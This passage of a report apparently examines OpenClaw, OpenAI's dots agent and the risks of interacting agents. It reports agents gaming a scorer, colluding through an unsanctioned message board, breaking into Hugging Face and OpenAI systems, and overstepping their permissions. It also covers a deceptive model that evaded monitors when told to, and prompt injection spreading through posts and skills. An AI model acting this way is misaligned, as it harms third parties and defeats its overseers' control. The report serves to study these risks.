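There is little sign of this yet. Franzen reported that public interest in OpenClaw had fallen substantially since its peak in March, soon after the hire. But viral products usually fade, and Anthropic's new charges and the arrival of simpler agents probably contributed. The number of contributors grew over the same period. OpenAI's incentives changed on 29 September, though, when it launched dots and began competing with OpenClaw for some of the same users. Releasebot recorded release work on OpenClaw on 11 November, but that was only about six weeks after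 the launch, too soon to show whether OpenAI will keep supporting a free alternative to its own product.

### Use beyond OpenAI

If OpenAI did lose interest, other companies, including Microsoft, would have reasons to keep OpenClaw going. In February, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called OpenClaw a security risk and compared it to a virus. But by May, Microsoft was testing an OpenClaw-based program called ClawPilot on its own staff, under the name Project Lobster. It then announced Microsoft Scout, a set of always-on corporate agents that use OpenClaw's technology. According to OpenClaw, Microsoft contributes improvements to the shared code, which saves it from having to maintain its own version.

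Smaller organisations can also run OpenClaw without relying on OpenAI. The United Nations University describes a deployment in which each user's agent runs in a sandbox and connects to a model server that the administrator controls. Users don't need an account with an AI company. This shows that OpenClaw can be more independent and safer than it is by default, at least for an organisation with an administrator to set it up.

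The Chinese companies Tencent and Z.ai have announced services based on OpenClaw, and developers in China have adapted it to DeepSeek's models and Chinese messaging apps. Tencent can share newly found weaknesses directly with the project. Much of this use brings OpenAI no revenue, and OpenAI would find it hard to stop.

In March, the Chinese government restricted the use of OpenClaw by state agencies, state-owned companies and banks. It cited the risk of leaked or deleted data, and also the program's energy use. These objections to giving an agent broad access to office computers would apply whoever employed Steinberger. Local governments in several Chinese technology centres meanwhile announced measures to build an industry around OpenClaw, so the restrictions were not a national ban.

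The total number of users is uncertain. OpenClaw says that 4.5 million "new claws" are "being born every week", but does not define a claw. That weekly figure is 33 times 凤凰网's estimate of 135,000 running copies in total, so it may include tests, temporary copies and several agents for one person. Event sign-ups are a smaller but clearer measure. Nearly 30,000 people signed up for ClawCon, which held 34 gatherings in 16 countries in five months.

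## What can go wrong when capable agents interact?

Agents that interact can pass harmful instructions to one another, build on one another's mistakes and make it hard to say who is responsible. The first cases around OpenClaw were mostly embarrassing. But in July 2026, less than three months before OpenAI launched dots, about 700 of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into another company's systems during a test.

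### Moltbook and an unwanted dating profile

In late January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, the social network that helped make OpenClaw famous. Agents posted there and replied to one another, and people were supposed to stay out.

People got onto Moltbook anyway. By early February, a Wired reporter had joined the site himself, and The Verge had reported that humans were "infiltrating" it. It is hard to say how much of the content people wrote, because readers could not tell whether an agent had composed a post by itself, an agent had written it on its owner's instructions, or a person had typed it. A strange or alarming post was therefore weak evidence of what agents do when left alone.

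The site was also insecure. At the start of February, the technology news site 404 Media reported that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on Moltbook. An intruder could have posted under a popular agent's name, and other agents would have read the post as genuine. If those agents had access to their owners' email or files, a prompt injection in the post could have done serious damage.

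Jack Luo, a computer science student, set up his OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and connected it to sites for agents, including Moltbook. He later found that it had made him a profile on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site where agents act for people, and was screening possible matches. He had not told it to do this, and he said the profile didn't reflect who he was. The news agency AFP found that another MoltMatch profile used a Malaysian model's photos without her consent. Unlike Luo, who could change his agent's instructions, she presumably had no control over the agent behind the profile.

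### How trouble spreads between agents

A harmful instruction can reach an agent through a skill as well as through a post. In January 2026, security researchers at Cisco tested an OpenClaw skill by an outside developer and found that it contained a prompt injection and sent data elsewhere without the user's knowledge. They also found that the skill repository did too little to keep malicious submissions out. A skill can be more dangerous than a malicious email because users install it so that their agent will follow its instructions.

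If agents also message one another, the instruction can spread to agents whose owners never installed the skill. Suppose each compromised agent sends the instruction to *n* others, and each recipient obeys with probability *p*. Each compromised agent then compromises *n* × *p* others on average. The number of newly compromised agents grows with each round of messages if *n* × *p* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

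OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model behind dots resisted 99.79% of prompt injections hidden in outside material, up from 96.23%. Suppose an attack started from one compromised agent and every agent messaged 50 others. At the earlier rate, each compromised agent would compromise about 1.9 others (50 × 0.0377), and the fifth round alone would compromise about 24 agents. At Astra's rate, each would compromise about 0.1 others (50 × 0.0021), so the attack would die out almost immediately. These averages may mislead, though, because an attack that fools one copy of a model may fool most of them.

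Accidental errors can spread the same way. If Ben's agent misreads Thursday as Tuesday, Anna's agent may book the wrong evening and tell two more friends' agents, which treat the date as settled. In laboratory tests, agents have dropped correct answers after reading other agents' wrong ones.

Responsibility is harder to settle when several owners are involved. Suppose a malicious skill makes Anna's agent send Ben's agent a false bill, and Ben's agent pays it. The skill's author is to blame but may be impossible to find. The others involved can each reasonably blame someone else: Anna, who installed the skill; Ben, who let his agent pay bills; the registry that listed the skill; and the companies that made the agents.

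### The Hugging Face break-in

In July, OpenAI's agents caused serious harm without any malicious outsider. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to use a particular software weakness to retrieve data. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

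METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found an unsanctioned way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face and obtained some private data before the company cut them off on 13 July. Agents then took over part of OpenAI's own research systems before OpenAI noticed on 19 July.

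The trouble began when agents got stuck on tasks that nobody could solve and looked for ways to cheat. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be exploited in the required way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

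They found one within four hours. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag they had obtained improperly. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by one of the investigators, also lists other reasons, including finding solutions to particular tasks and getting credentials the group could share. OpenAI's version of the test didn't actually check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have passed with the ones they already had.

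METR thinks the group of agents achieved things that even a long-running single agent probably could not have. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others specialised or recruited helpers. Some ruined their own chances of passing to gather information for the rest. But the agents also got in one another's way, and they had found no general way to fool the scorer by the end of the period METR studied.

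Agents can pass harmful instructions to each other. In one exchange, an agent reasoned that it should not do unauthorised damage to the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, and stopped. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission, though neither had any authority over Hugging Face. Some other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, but over 90% of those already established on the board joined in.

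OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training agents to work together. If so, this is a problem for the future Altman predicted. Agents have to cooperate to be useful in a team, but training them to do so may also make them too ready to help agents they should ignore.

METR's figures for the scale of the incident are more reliable than its account of the motives. The counts come from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 records of agents' work. The records were so long that METR had GPT-5.6 Sol agents read most of them, though the same model was behind about 5% of the attackers. METR caught the agents reading the records making errors and could not rule out that they had misled it. OpenAI chose the dates METR could study and could remove confidential details from the report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to the model.

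OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It shut down the research model mainly responsible and paused training of its newest models. It also began requiring automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. It is now training agents to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the largest training run it had paused.

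OpenAI also admitted that one of its teams saw agents using a message board in late May, but that the people handling a related security problem in July did not know how significant this was. It says its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. But it improved that monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so this does not show how well the monitoring would catch a different kind of attack.

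### Test agents and personal agents

The agents in the July test differed from dots in several ways.

| | Agents in the July test | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Mostly an internal research model; about 5% GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra at launch |
| Work | Hacking tasks, some of them impossible | Errands and office work |
| Contact with other agents | Not allowed, but about 1,200 managed it | Their own subagents; outside agents only at the owner's request |
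| Protections | Fewer than in OpenAI's products, and no monitoring of reasoning | Automated checks, monitoring and the owner's approval for some actions |

Astra played no part in the incident, according to Fortune (2026), although it is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which did.

The protections seem to matter a great deal. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks computer systems while working on ExploitGym. Giving the model the instructions and harness it has in ChatGPT could cut the rate of attacks by a factor of more than 100. This is good evidence against using the break-in to predict what dots will do. It also means OpenAI's customers depend heavily on the software around the model, since GPT-5.6 Sol was already a public product when copies of it joined the attack.

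### The model OpenAI withheld

On 28 September, the day before it launched dots, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to the model dots use. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said Astra showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to release Astra in October. The company had expected it to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released on 29 September, is a different model.

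These faults would be especially serious in a personal agent. Owners can't supervise an agent that works all day, so they depend on it to report honestly and to ask before exceeding its instructions. According to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, Altman pitched dots as something to trust with "ambitious pieces of work", like a "high agency engineer". But too much initiative can lead an engineer or an agent to go beyond what people asked.

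OpenAI said the older GPT-6 Astra was safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, OpenAI found about half as many signs of more serious misconduct with Astra as with Sol. But Astra was harder to monitor. It had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI had not found Astra doing this without being told to, but acknowledged that it needs ways to check its models that do not depend on reading their reasoning.

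### Did OpenAI release dots too soon?

OpenAI argues that a dot's approval rules, a well-tested model and several automated checks together make the remaining risk of the release acceptable. The tests of dots it published on launch day partly support this. In one, OpenAI ran dots 100 times and sent 500 emails in each run, a third of them attacks. No attack succeeded. With only 100 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% per run, but few owners will ever receive 166 well-made attacks at once.

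OpenAI's human testers found weaknesses, including in how dots handled sensitive information. OpenAI changed the approval rules and retested some of the cases. It released dots with some known weaknesses because the attacks usually required a lot of preparation and either advanced techniques or an owner who had given the dot very broad permission. That argument is reasonable for ordinary criminals, but less so for an attacker with a valuable target and plenty of time.

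OpenAI launched dots 34 days after publishing its account of the Hugging Face incident and one day after confirming that a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was too deceptive to release, which gave critics an obvious objection. Scribner (2026), in *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference*, noted that the launch came while OpenAI faced "intense scrutiny" over whether anyone can safely control increasingly independent AI. The decision to withhold Astra can support either side. OpenAI was willing to give up a major release when its tests went badly, but those tests also showed that a newer model can be less trustworthy than the one it was meant to replace, and dots' owners will presumably get newer models over time.

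OpenAI's results are a better reason for caution than the dates are. When a warning prohibited an action, Astra tried to get around the warning in 15–17% of runs. It did much better when a separate model could block the action, and never completed a prohibited one.

Dots also tended to exceed their instructions more often in longer sessions. OpenAI gave them a first task, several related tasks and a final task. Permissions differed between tasks, and dots often had to work them out from context. They overstepped in 8.6% of runs with five middle tasks and 19.7% of runs with ten, which is at least one or two oversteps per hundred tasks. None was severe, and typical examples were carrying information from one task to another or editing a shared document. OpenAI made the tests difficult, but a dot may do hundreds of tasks in a few months.

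Approvals are a weak defence against this kind of mistake, because a dot that has misjudged its permissions has no reason to ask for approval. Its owner may learn of the mistake only when a colleague asks why a private detail has appeared in a shared file.

On this evidence, it was defensible to release dots with limits on what they could do alone. The case for letting them deal freely with other people's agents is much weaker. OpenAI tested how dots react to other agents by showing them a saved message board containing harmful instructions. Dots followed none of the instructions and never engaged with the board. Their rules also discourage contact with outside agents unless the owner asks. But the test didn't include agents that could reply, set a deadline or offer help in return, as the agents in July did.
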